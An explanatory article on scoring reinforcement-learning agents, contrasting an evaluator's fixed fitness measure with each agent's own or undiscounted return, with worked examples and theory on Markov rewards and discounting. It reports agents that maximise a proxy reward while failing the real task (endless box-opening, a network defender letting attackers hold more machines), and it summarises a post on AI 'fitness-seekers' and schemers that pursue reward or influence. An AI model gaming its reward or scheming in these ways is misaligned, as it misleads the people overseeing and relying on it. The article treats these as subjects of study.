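# Fitness and undiscounted return as measures of reinforcement-learning agents with different reward functions

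## What a reinforcement-learning agent optimises, and how it can be scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal, the reward. The agent acts and receives a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that it receives larger rewards more often, without anyone showing it the right action. The modern field took shape in the 1980s, when ideas about trial-and-error learning from animal psychology merged with the mathematics of optimal control.

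Engineers who train such agents choose the rule that produces the numbers, and they often try several rules on the same task. To find out which of the resulting agents did best, they can add up the reward each one collected under its own rule. Or they can ignore those rewards and score every agent's behaviour by a single measure called fitness, a term from evolutionary biology. The two methods can rank the same agents very differently.

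### A small world with food in boxes

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, built a six-by-six grid world. Walls divide it into four rooms, with gaps that let the agent through. Two of the corners contain boxes. A closed box always holds food. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one time step, and the agent can eat only during that step. After that, the box is fully open and the food has escaped. At each step, an open box closes with probability 0.1 and then holds food again.

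The *state* is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose an action. In this world it has six parts: the agent's two coordinates, whether it is hungry, the condition of each box, and whether there is food on the agent's square. The *actions* are to move north, south, east or west, to open, and to eat. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. Two examples are "walk to the nearest closed box, open it, eat" and wandering at random.

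The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number at each step. One reward function might give 1 for a meal and 0 for everything else; another might give 1 for a meal and 0.2 for opening a box. The walls, boxes and food are the same under both, but the different numbers lead the agent to learn a different policy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, counts the reward computation as part of the agent's surroundings, even when it physically happens inside a robot or an animal, because it defines the task and the agent cannot change it.

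A score also needs a beginning and an end. Many tasks break up into *episodes*, self-contained runs such as one game of chess, after which the world resets. Each agent in the box world instead went through one unbroken *lifetime*, of 10,000 steps in one version of the experiment and 20,000 in another. It had to find out where the boxes were along the way, so a score for the lifetime includes its poor early performance. *Evaluating RL Algorithms*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, distinguishes judging a learner by the policy it ends up with from judging it by the reward it receives while still learning. The final policy may matter most if the agent can practise safely before anyone deploys it, but the reward along the way also matters if the agent has to learn after it is deployed.

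An agent's *history* is the full record of what it observed and did over an episode or a lifetime. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) write it as an alternating sequence of observations and actions, with no separate entries for reward. If a reward function depends only on what the history records, anyone who has the history can calculate the rewards afterwards, even if the agent never trained on that reward function.

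The *return* is what the rewards add up to. Over n steps, with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the simplest version is the plain sum:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … + rₙ

This is the undiscounted return. It runs into trouble when the interaction has no end, since an agent that receives 1 at every step for ever has an infinite total, and so does an agent that receives 2. Most learning algorithms therefore work with a discounted return, which uses a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the *discount factor*, to shrink each reward according to how long it takes to arrive:

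r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Singh and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a meal on the 101st step counts for about 0.37 of a meal on the first. Researchers often train an agent on the discounted sum of rewards and then report the undiscounted sum. Poole and Mackworth point out that the usual graph of cumulative reward shows the undiscounted total, although the algorithm was optimising the discounted one.

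How does the reward shape behaviour? The agents in the box world used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate, for every pair of state and action, of the discounted reward that will follow. After each step the agent corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (r + γ × best estimate in the next state)

Here r is the reward just received and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small fixed probability it takes a random one so that it keeps exploring. The formula includes the reward and the next state, so any separate count of meals the experimenter keeps can influence learning only if the experimenter builds it into r.

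### The designer, the training reward and the evaluator

The designer's goal, the reward signal that trains the agent, and the score an evaluator gives it at the end are distinct. They are easy to conflate if we imagine one person who wants a task done, writes a reward function that captures it, and judges the agent by its total reward.

Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to use the reward to tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their chess example, the designer should reward only winning, because if the agent also gets reward for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

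In practice, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else may represent the goal accurately, but an agent that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from, so designers add rewards for intermediate steps. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They distinguish the training reward from the true task performance metric, a function that assigns one number to a whole trajectory. They also note that the reward function is often also the measure of success, in which case a designer who adjusts the reward to speed up learning changes that measure too.

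A reward function can fail to capture the designer's goal even when the designer is careful. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues consider a designer who has a task in mind and must find a reward function that will get a learning agent to do it. The task might be a set of acceptable behaviours, or an ordering of behaviours from better to worse. Abel and colleagues prove that for some combinations of environment and task no such function exists, so long as the reward is of the standard kind that depends only on the agent's most recent experience. Even where a faithful reward exists, the designer may be unable to write it down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from that difficulty and distinguishes r\*, the reward function that represents what the designer prefers, from r̂, the *proxy reward* that the agent optimises.

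The evaluator can also be separate from both the person who chooses the reward function and the person whose preferences it is meant to satisfy. In the experiment in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners chose a reward function to satisfy a domain expert's preferences, and a formula scored the agent by counting the time steps on which it was not hungry. The researchers generated the expert's preferences from the same formula, so the preferences and the scores agreed by construction, which is not guaranteed in a real project.

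Most work on reinforcement-learning algorithms takes the reward as given and studies how to collect more of it. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis complained that such research ignores how the agent's goals relate to the designer's. This omission causes problems mainly when the agents being compared have different reward functions.

### Three agents and two rankings

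*Fitness* is a score that the evaluator gives a history, using the same rule for every agent and choosing that rule independently of the agents' reward functions. An agent's *own return* is the undiscounted sum of the rewards it collected under the reward function it trained on. A *reference reward* is a reward function that the evaluator chooses before the comparison and applies to every agent's behaviour, so a return computed with it is a measure of fitness.

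Take an invented example in a variant of the box world. The grid now holds many more boxes, most of them empty, and three agents live in it for equally long. Agent A's reward function gives 1 per meal and nothing else. Agent B's gives 1 per meal and 0.2 for each box it opens. Agent C's gives 1 per meal and 1 per box. At the end of their lifetimes the evaluator has these figures:

| Agent | Reward per meal | Reward per box | Meals eaten | Boxes opened | Own return |
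|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 60 | 200 | 100 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 10 | 400 | 410 |

In the last column, Agent A gets 40 from its meals. Agent B gets 60 from meals and 0.2 × 200 = 40 from boxes, for a total of 100. Agent C gets 10 from meals and 400 from boxes, for a total of 410. C therefore has the highest own return, about four times B's, and A has the lowest.

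If fitness is the number of meals, B scores 60, A scores 40 and C scores 10, so C comes last despite having by far the largest return. The evaluator would get the same scores by using A's reward function as the reference reward for all three agents, since that function counts only meals. A's own return therefore equals its fitness, which is not true of B or C.

Even people who know the field write reward functions that lead to behaviour like Agent C's. Booth and colleagues also watched 30 practitioners design rewards for a world similar to the box world, in which the agent has to drink before it can eat and the task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. One participant's function gave the agent 0.3 for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that function is to stay at the water and keep drinking indefinitely.

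A recent study in computer security provides a similar example from real training runs. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to defend simulated networks against an attacker, using several different reward functions. One function deducted a point only on steps when the attacker held every machine in the network. Another deducted a point for each machine the attacker held. In one setting, where the attacker moved first and the defender could place decoys, agents with the all-or-nothing penalty averaged a total of 0.0 (to the nearest tenth) over a 100-step episode, the highest total their reward function allows. Agents with the per-machine penalty averaged −492.9.

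The researchers then scored both groups by the number of machines the attacker held during each step, which does not depend on the reward function. The agents with the near-perfect total had let the attacker hold 9.3 machines on average, against 4.1 for the agents that were almost 500 points behind. (Both figures are averages over networks of 2 to 50 machines.) The two measures agreed about the agents whose reward was 1 for every step that ended with a clean network. Those agents collected the full 100 points and tied with one other group for the lowest count, 0.9. Bates and colleagues write that evaluation by episodic reward "lacks an external frame of reference". Their own count needs a complete view of the simulator, which no defender of a real network has, so it can be used to score agents in the laboratory but not after they are deployed.

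Both rankings of A, B and C have some justification. Own return adds up the rewards that drove each agent's learning, and by that standard agent C, with 410, seems to have done very well. The meal count scores all three agents by the same rule, but someone had to choose meals as the measure. An owner who wanted boxes opened would rank C first without looking at any agent's reward. It is therefore unclear which ranking, if either, shows which agent is better.

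## Fitness: a score fixed independently of the reward

Animals are born with some rewards, such as the pleasure of eating or exploring somewhere new. Singh, Lewis and Barto suggested that evolution favoured these rewards because animals that had them reproduced more successfully. An engineer can similarly judge an artificial agent's reward function by the agent's fitness, meaning how well the agent does when it learns from that function. Biologists have several rival definitions of fitness.

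### The fitness function and the optimal reward function

Singh, Lewis and colleagues give the fuller definition in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A fitness function F maps the history h of one whole lifetime to a single number, F(h). They place no other restriction on it. F might count meals or offspring, or it might be 1 if the agent is still alive at the end and 0 otherwise. It can also depend on the order of events, or on how an early event relates to a much later one.

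A single lifetime is weak evidence about a reward function, since the agent may have started near the food or stumbled on it by a random move. Singh and colleagues therefore average F over many lifetimes in many environments, and look for the reward function with the highest average:

r\* = arg max (r ∈ R) 𝔼 (E ∼ P) 𝔼 (h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩) F(h)

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the agent, complete with its learning algorithm, its way of representing states and all its parameters. Only the reward function is left blank.
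- R is the set of reward functions that this agent is able to use, r is one candidate from the set, and A(r) is the agent with that candidate filled in.
- P is a probability distribution over environments, and E is one environment drawn from it.
- ⟨A(r), E⟩ is the agent living out its lifetime in that environment. Chance affects what happens, so the same agent and environment can produce many different histories, and h is one of them.
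- 𝔼 is an average weighted by probability. The inner one averages over histories within an environment, and the outer one averages over environments.
- "arg max" picks out the candidate r for which the double average of F(h) is largest. That candidate, r\*, is the *optimal reward function*.

The choice of P matters as much as the choice of F. Suppose there are two possible worlds and two reward functions. With the first reward function, the agent eats 90 meals in one world and 10 in the other. With the second, it eats 60 in each. If the worlds are equally likely, the averages are 50 and 60, so the second reward function is better. If the 90-meal world comes up 80% of the time, the averages are 74 and 60, so the first reward function is better. The answer also depends on A, because a reward function that suits one learning algorithm may be a poor choice for another, so r\* is always the optimal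 reward function for a particular agent.

In practice nobody can calculate these averages exactly, so Singh and colleagues estimated them. For each candidate reward function in the box world, they sampled environments, ran the agent through a lifetime in each one, computed F and took the mean. They repeated this for a coarse grid of learning rates and exploration rates and kept the best result, so that no reward function scored poorly merely because its agent learned at the wrong speed. They compared 54,000 candidates this way. They called the winner a good reward function rather than the best one, because there might be a better one outside the set they searched.

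The researcher looks for a good reward function r, guided only by the fitness F. Within that search, an agent given a candidate r uses only that reward to look for a good policy during its lifetime.

### Rewarding the agent for fitness itself

The *fitness-based reward* is the reward function whose sum over a lifetime equals the fitness of that lifetime. If F counts children, for example, it gives 1 at each birth and 0 at every other step. Singh and colleagues require R to contain this function. The optimal reward function, r\*, has the highest expected fitness in R, so its expected fitness is never lower than that of the fitness-based reward.

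Their experiments use the term a little more loosely. In the box world they count a reward function as fitness-based if it gives one number, c, on every step when the agent has just eaten and a smaller number, d, on every other step. An agent that eats n meals in a lifetime of T steps then collects

cn + d(T − n) = dT + (c − d)n

The best such function they found for the 10,000-step lifetime had c = 0.7 and d = −0.005, which makes the total −50 + 0.705n. An agent that ate 500 meals would have a return of 302.5. The return rises with the number of meals, so both measures rank lifetimes of the same length in the same order. If some agents lived longer than others, the term dT would differ between them and the order could change.

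### The discount factor belongs to the agent

Singh and colleagues stress that the discount factor γ is a parameter of the agent and is not used to calculate fitness. Suppose an agent can walk to one meal that is 10 steps away or to two meals that are 100 steps away. With γ = 0.99, the near meal has a discounted value of 0.90 and the distant pair 0.73, so the agent should learn to take the near one. With γ = 0.999, the values are 0.99 and 1.81, so it should learn to take the pair. Fitness is one meal for the first choice and two for the second, whatever γ the agent used, so changing γ can change fitness only by changing what the agent does.

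F can take any form, so an evaluator can discount if delay really matters. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) scores an agent by a discounted sum, over its whole lifetime, of the reward that defines the task. The agent learns from a different reward function with its own discount factor, and the paper's equations use separate symbols for the two factors.

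### What independence requires

A score is independent of the reward function if it stays the same when the reward function is swapped and the history is held fixed. Suppose Agents B and C, from the example with many empty boxes, behaved identically, each eating 60 meals and opening 200 boxes. B's own return would still be 100, but C's would be 260, because C's reward function gives 1 per box instead of 0.2. Own return therefore depends on the reward function, whereas fitness, if it is the number of meals, would be 60 for both agents.

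Agent i's own return, Gᵢ(h), is the sum of the rewards that its reward function assigns to the history h. Fitness, F(h), has no subscript because it is the same function for every agent.

To be independent of the reward, F has to ignore any reward entries in the history h. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) leaves open whether an agent computes its reward internally or receives it as a special number within each observation. If the reward arrives in the observations, it becomes part of the history, and an evaluator could define F as the sum of the reward entries in h. This F would apply the same formula to every agent, but it would still score each agent by its own return, because the agent's own reward function produced the entries.

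F can be a sum of rewards and still be fixed independently of the agents' reward functions. Undiscounted return under a reference reward qualifies as fitness because it depends only on the history, even if an agent in the comparison trained on that same reward. Zheng and colleagues compare their learned reward functions with several baselines, including agents that train directly on the task reward and agents that get a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. They score all the agents by the task reward, including those that train on it.

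The system in *Eureka* (2023) also scores each policy with a fitness function separate from the reward used to train it. A language model writes the reward functions as code, and the system trains a policy on each one. One baseline trains directly on the fitness function. In a task with a kettle and two simulated robot hands, a policy trained on the human-written reward had a success rate of 0.11, compared with 0.91 for one trained on the system's first revision of that reward. Because the revision changed what the reward values meant, comparing the two policies' training totals would have revealed little about which one handled the kettle better.

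F can also use information that the agent could not observe, as long as the evaluator records the same kind of information for every agent. Bowling and colleagues consider a designer who has a separate stream of observations and may see more than the agent does. The count of captured machines in the network defence study is a fitness measure that uses such information.

F can also be independent without measuring anything worthwhile. If the evaluator of Agents A, B and C uses C's reward function as the reference, the agents score 90, 260 and 410, respectively. This is as much a fitness measure as counting meals, but it reverses the positions of A and C. An evaluator who chooses F after seeing the results can therefore often find a reference reward that favours a preferred agent, which is a good reason to choose F before the comparison.

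### A lifetime or a final policy

A score for the whole lifetime and a score for the final policy can disagree about which agent is better. Here is an invented case with two agents that each live for 100 episodes:

| Agent | Early episodes | Later episodes | Lifetime total | Final policy, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 episodes, 2 meals each | 90 episodes, 8 meals each | 740 | 8 |
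| Slow learner | 60 episodes, 2 meals each | 40 episodes, 10 meals each | 520 | 10 |

The fast learner has the higher lifetime fitness, by 220 meals, but the slow learner has the better final policy. Which agent has the higher fitness depends on the length of the lifetime. If both continue at their final rates, their totals are equal at 1,620 meals after 210 episodes, and the slow learner is ahead from then on. An evaluator who reports lifetime fitness should therefore report the length of the lifetime too.

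An evaluator can also use the same definition to score the final policy, by letting F count only the meals in the last episode. One episode is a small sample, so it is usually better to stop the learning, run the final policy many times and average the results. The evaluator then applies F to the test episodes and leaves the training history out of the score.

Zheng and colleagues chose the lifetime measure because they wanted to know how a reward function affects learning. One of their grid worlds hides a goal in a place that stays the same for a lifetime of 200 episodes and then moves. An agent has to search for the goal in its early episodes and can use what it finds in all the later ones. A score for the last episode alone would be the same for an agent that found the goal in episode 5 and one that found it in episode 150. Zheng and colleagues accept that the return in the final episode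 could be the right measure for someone with a different idea of a good reward function. But they report that optimising for the whole lifetime sometimes gave better results even when they judged the agents by return per episode.

Some problems have no final policy to score. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) studies settings in which the best agents never stop learning. It defines an agent as a function from everything that has happened so far to the probabilities of its next action, so learning is part of the agent's behaviour from the start. Freezing such an agent makes it a different agent, so testing the frozen copy would not measure how well the original does.

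### Can a sum of rewards reproduce any fitness function?

The fitness-based reward assumes that some reward function adds up to F. If a reward may depend on the whole history, one always does. The designer can give the agent 0 at every step except the last, and F(h) at the last. Bowling and colleagues describe a way to spread the payment out, which is to reward each step by the amount that it changes the score. Write h₁ for the history after one step, h₂ for the history after two, and so on, and let the empty history score 0. The rewards then add up to

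F(h₁) + [F(h₂) − F(h₁)] + … + [F(hₙ) − F(hₙ₋₁)] = F(hₙ)

because everything but the last term cancels. This works only if the sum is undiscounted, since a discount factor would multiply the matching terms by different amounts.

Bowling and colleagues point out that such a reward may require memory of everything that has happened, which an agent or observer with limited memory does not have. Most algorithms instead use a *Markov* reward function, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, such as its current state and action. The formal definition in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* lets reward depend on the whole history, while the one in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* restricts it to the latest action and observation.

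Markov rewards cannot reproduce every fitness function. Abel, Dabney and colleagues give a counterexample in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* with two states and two actions, where the agent must take each action in exactly one of the states. As an illustration, suppose an agent walks through two rooms, once each, and pulls either the left or the right lever in each room. Its fitness is 1 if it pulls opposite levers and 0 if it pulls the same one twice.

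Suppose a Markov reward function ranked these histories correctly. If the agent pulled left in the first room, pulling right in the second must give a higher total than pulling left. The reward from the first room is the same either way, so right must have the larger reward in the second room. But if the agent pulled right in the first room, the same argument shows that left must have the larger reward in the second room. No pair of rewards can satisfy both conditions, even if the reward from the second room is discounted.

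The counterexample depends on what counts as the state. If the agent's state in the second room includes the lever it pulled in the first, a reward that depends on state and action can give 1 for pulling the opposite lever and 0 for pulling the same one. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that resolves the original example by enriching the state in this way. The drawback is that the agent has more states to learn about.

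Abel and colleagues measured how often this happens using random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and they checked whether any Markov reward could make those policies better than all the others. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no such reward, and the share of tasks with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an algorithm that constructs a suitable reward, or determines that none exists, in a reasonable amount of computing time.

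A fitness function can handle some of their impossible tasks. But in another of their examples, the acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. The two policies produce the same histories, so any F must give them the same score.

### The conditions for a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a Markov reward is enough. They start with someone who has preferences between probability distributions over histories, and they list five conditions, or axioms, that those preferences must meet. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

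1. Completeness: for any two distributions, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: a person who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence (a different idea from the independence of F): mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

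Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when they rank options by the average of some numerical score. An evaluator who ranks agents by average fitness therefore satisfies all four.

Some sensible standards do not give each history a fixed score. For example, an evaluator may want as much as possible of one quantity, provided that the average of a second quantity does not fall below zero. A history that is bad on the second quantity may then be acceptable if other histories make up for it. Bowling and colleagues show that standards of this type can violate both independence and continuity. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that rewards with several components can single out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. According to Bowling and colleagues, gaining that extra power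 also means violating at least one axiom. Rewards with several components also lack the single number that makes fitness easy to compare.

For a fitness function, then, everything turns on the fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible continuations, X and Y, and put the same step t in front of each. The axiom requires that

F(t, then X) − F(t, then Y) = γ(t) × [F(X) − F(Y)]

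where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on t. In other words, an earlier step may shrink the difference between two continuations, or wipe it out, but may not reverse it. The levers break this rule, because pulling left in the first room makes right the better choice in the second, and pulling right makes it the worse one.

An ordinary undiscounted sum requires γ(t) to be 1 at every step. A count of meals meets this requirement, since each meal adds 1 to the score whatever the agent ate before. Now suppose F is 1 for an agent that eats at least once and 0 for an agent that never eats. Nothing after the first meal changes F, so γ(t) must be 0 on a step with a meal and 1 on every other step. A Markov reward can therefore express this F if the discount is allowed to drop to zero after a meal. A plain sum can express it only if the state records that the agent has already eaten or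 the episode ends at the first meal, because otherwise the agent would be rewarded again for its second meal.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable Markov reward exists if and only if all five axioms hold, and they have formalised the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The result depends on how they connect preferences to rewards. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) regard that connection as one choice among many. They cite recent work on goals such as keeping a total within a given range, and leave a full survey of the alternatives to future research.

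### What the agent pursues

A high fitness score does not show that the agent was trying to achieve fitness. Kaj Sotala argues for a similar distinction in biology in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Sotala imagines a breeder who likes light-coloured moths and starts with 100 moths, in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the light version. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, along with 75% of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. In the next generation, the light version makes up 67.5% of the copies. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the light version has a fitness of 45 and the dark version 32.5, which are the numbers of copies each original copy leaves on average.

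The breeder was selecting for light moths. The fitness figures measure how strongly this selection favoured the light gene, and the dark gene would have had the higher fitness if the breeder had preferred dark moths. Sotala concludes that it is misleading to say evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness and then expect humans to pursue it. On this account, evolution selected for particular traits, such as caring for one's children, and the traits it favoured changed with the surroundings.

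The comparison with reinforcement learning holds only in part. Genetic fitness is a by-product of whatever happens to be under selection, whereas the evaluator chooses F in advance and keeps it constant. Singh and colleagues search through thousands of reward functions for the one with the highest average F, so F is the target of their search, but the agent's learning algorithm uses only r. In a world where every box contains food, an agent rewarded for eating and another rewarded for opening boxes might eat equally often and have equal fitness, if the second had a habit of eating what it found. If the boxes were then empty and the food lay elsewhere, the first agent would have a reason to look for it, while the second could go on opening boxes.

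Writers on AI safety also use "fitness" in another sense. *Fitness-Seekers*, by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research (January 2026), uses it for how effectively a motivation leads to its own selection, through the behaviour it produces, during an AI system's training and deployment. A fitness-seeker is an AI motivated to be selected, or to get something closely tied to selection, such as a high reward on the current episode. Fitness in this sense depends on the training reward, whereas Singh and colleagues' F must be independent of it. If training kept whatever behaviour earned the most reward for opening boxes, Agent C's habits would be very fit in Mallen's sense, although C ate only 10 meals.

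Mallen, too, separates fitness from motive. Besides fitness-seekers, the post describes schemers, which seek influence to achieve some further goal, and AIs with a patchwork of narrower motives that together lead to the same behaviour. All three could be almost maximally fit during training, so scores computed from their training histories would be nearly equal.

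## Undiscounted return: adding up reward without a discount

An evaluator who scores an agent by its own return has to decide how to add up its rewards. Most agents learn to maximise a discounted sum, but most researchers report the undiscounted sum. The behaviour that maximises one sum may not maximise the other, even when all the agents compared have the same reward function.

### Training on one sum and reporting the other

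Undiscounted return is discounted return with γ set to 1. With either sum, the agent tries to maximise the expected value, which is the average over all the histories its policy could produce.

If an agent received a reward of 1 at every step forever, its discounted return would be 1/(1 − γ). This number, the *effective horizon*, is a rough guide to how far ahead the agent looks. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that researchers usually train simulated robots with γ = 0.99 and then score them over 1,000 steps, ten times the effective horizon. The reward on the last step has a weight of about 0.00004 in training and 1 in the score.

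Researchers accept this mismatch because a discount makes learning more stable. In Q-learning, the agent corrects each estimate using its estimate for the next state, multiplied by γ. If the estimate for the next state is wrong by 10, it contributes an error of 9 when γ is 0.9 but 10 when γ is 1. Without a discount, errors can therefore travel round a loop of states without shrinking.

The undiscounted sum is better for reporting because it puts agents with different discount factors on one scale, and it often matches something people care about, such as the points in a game. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) discusses how policies are compared on the Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark of around 60 Atari games. If an algorithm learns two policies with different discount factors, it is unclear which policy is better, because each may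 be optimal for its own discount factor. Atari researchers avoid this problem by reporting the average undiscounted reward per episode. Castro thinks this practice may even be desirable as a kind of test, but that it deserves more thought than it gets.

Castro proposes that every paper state both {γ_train}, the set of discount factors used in training, and γ_eval, the discount factor used in the reported score. {γ_train} is a set because some agents learn with several discount factors at once. It may differ between algorithms, but γ_eval must be the same for all the algorithms in a comparison. For Atari, γ_eval would normally be 1.

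The Atari agents' training rewards also differ from the published scores because many researchers clip each reward to between −1 and 1 during training but report the original points. An agent trained this way cannot distinguish a gain of 1 point from a gain of 1,000. Its published score is the undiscounted return under a reference reward, and so a measure of fitness, although papers often just call it the agent's return.

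### Twelve points now or a hundred later

Suppose an agent has two options. One pays 12 points at once and ends the episode. The other pays 1 point on each of 100 steps. The discounted value of the second is

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹⁹ = (1 − γ¹⁰⁰)/(1 − γ)

| Discount factor | 12 at once | 1 on each of 100 steps | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 10.0 | 12 at once |
| 0.99 | 12 | 63.4 | 100 steps |
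| 0.999 | 12 | 95.2 | 100 steps |
| 1 (undiscounted) | 12 | 100 | 100 steps |

The options are equally good when γ is about 0.917. An agent with γ = 0.9 maximizes its discounted return by taking the 12 points, and more training would not improve on that. But its undiscounted return is 12 when it could have been 100, so a low undiscounted return doesn't prove that the learning algorithm failed.

In some tasks the discount doesn't change the best policy. If every episode has the same length and the only reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies every outcome by the same number. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy is also the same with or without a discount in a deterministic task that pays the same reward on every step until it ends, provided that the end state has a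 value of zero. In CartPole, for example, the agent gets 1 point for each step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, so a longer episode is better with or without a discount.

### When the discounted optimum has the lowest total

Yin and colleagues also construct a case in which the best policy for discounted return is the worst for undiscounted return. In a version with fixed numbers, an agent moves between room A and room B, which has an exit. In A, the agent can wait or walk to B, and it loses 1 point either way. In B, it can walk back to A, which earns it 0.9 points, or leave, which loses it 1 point and ends the episode.

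Suppose the agent starts in A with γ = 0.9. If it leaves as soon as it can, its discounted return is −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. If it walks back and forth forever, the first round trip contributes −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19, and each later trip contributes 0.81 times as much as the one before. The discounted return is then −0.19/(1 − 0.81) = −1, which is better than leaving. Without discounting, leaving has a return of −2, but each round trip loses 0.1, so the return for walking back and forth falls to −∞, the lowest possible.

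In the original example, the reward for walking back is equal to γ. Yin and colleagues conclude that raising γ does not solve the problem, however close it gets to 1, but this is true of their example only because the reward function changes whenever γ does. With the reward fixed at 0.9, an agent with γ = 0.99 values the endless walk at about −5.5 and leaving at −1.99, so it leaves. Similarly, David Blackwell showed in 1962 that in every finite problem with fixed rewards, the set of optimal policies stops changing once γ is above some threshold below 1. However, the threshold depends on the problem and may be very close to 1.

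Yin and colleagues also prove a limit on how much undiscounted return an agent can lose by learning from the discounted sum. The limit has three terms. Two of them shrink to zero as the agent's estimates come to satisfy the discounted learning equation. The third does not:

2 × L × √ξ × (1 − γ) × M

L is the length of the longest possible episode, and M is a cap on the size of the agent's estimates. ξ measures how badly the training data cover the situations a policy might lead to, and is 1 at best. More training does not change this term, which is infinite if episodes can go on for ever.

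The bound is loose, however. With rewards between 0 and 1, episodes of 1,000 steps, γ = 0.99, M = 100 and perfect coverage, the third term is 2,000, although no policy can lose more than 1,000 points. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the loss, so examples like the two rooms are needed to show that a loss can occur.

Their experiments provide some evidence that the mismatch matters in practice. In simulated control tasks with γ = 0.97, episodes with the same discounted return could have very different undiscounted returns. They then added a constant to the rewards in each recorded episode, chosen so that the discounted returns increased with the original undiscounted returns. Performance improved in every task they tried with γ = 0.97, and in Lunar Lander it became comparable to performance with γ = 0.99.

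### Why training with a discount can raise the undiscounted total

In practice, training with a discount often gives a higher undiscounted return than training with γ = 1, even though γ = 1 is the obvious choice when undiscounted return is the goal.

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, studied a mismatch in how actor-critic methods discount reward. These methods learn both a policy, called the *actor*, and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates are used to work out which of the actor's actions turned out better than expected. In theory, the actor and critic should use the same discount factor, but programmers usually discount the critic's estimates and leave the matching discount out of the actor's updates.

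The researchers trained simulated robots with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, and the goal was to maximize undiscounted return. They tried critic discount factors of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, tuned the learning rate for each, and averaged the results of 30 runs. The best discount factor was below 1 in every task, and a discount factor of 1 usually made performance worse.

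One reason is variance. Suppose each reward includes independent noise with a variance of 1. Over 1,000 steps, the noise in the undiscounted sum has a variance of 1,000, but with γ = 0.99 it is only about 50. A critic that learns from such sums needs many more episodes to average out the noise when there is no discount. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the reduction by treating the discount as at least a 1 − γ chance at every step that the system jumps back to a fixed starting state, which gives randomness less time to build up.

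Zhang and colleagues tested whether variance was the whole explanation. They changed the critic to learn from the next reward plus its own estimate for the next state (*bootstrapping*), which removes most of the noise from later rewards. At γ = 1, this version did better than standard PPO in four tasks, but it still did better with a discount. They then gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next, which should help or at least do no harm. The results were roughly as expected with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 1 the extra samples made performance significantly worse in four of six tasks. This suggests that the critic was making poor estimates for states it had not trained on.

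In another experiment, the researchers removed the discount and had the critic predict the sum of rewards over the next H steps. The best H was usually below 1,024, even though a horizon of 1,024 covers a whole episode. But when the network had to learn predictions for all horizons up to 1,024, regardless of which one the actor used, the longest was almost always among the best for the actor. They think long-range predictions need different internal features that are harder to learn, and that a short horizon helps because the network doesn't have to learn them. They do not claim that a higher γ always makes learning harder.

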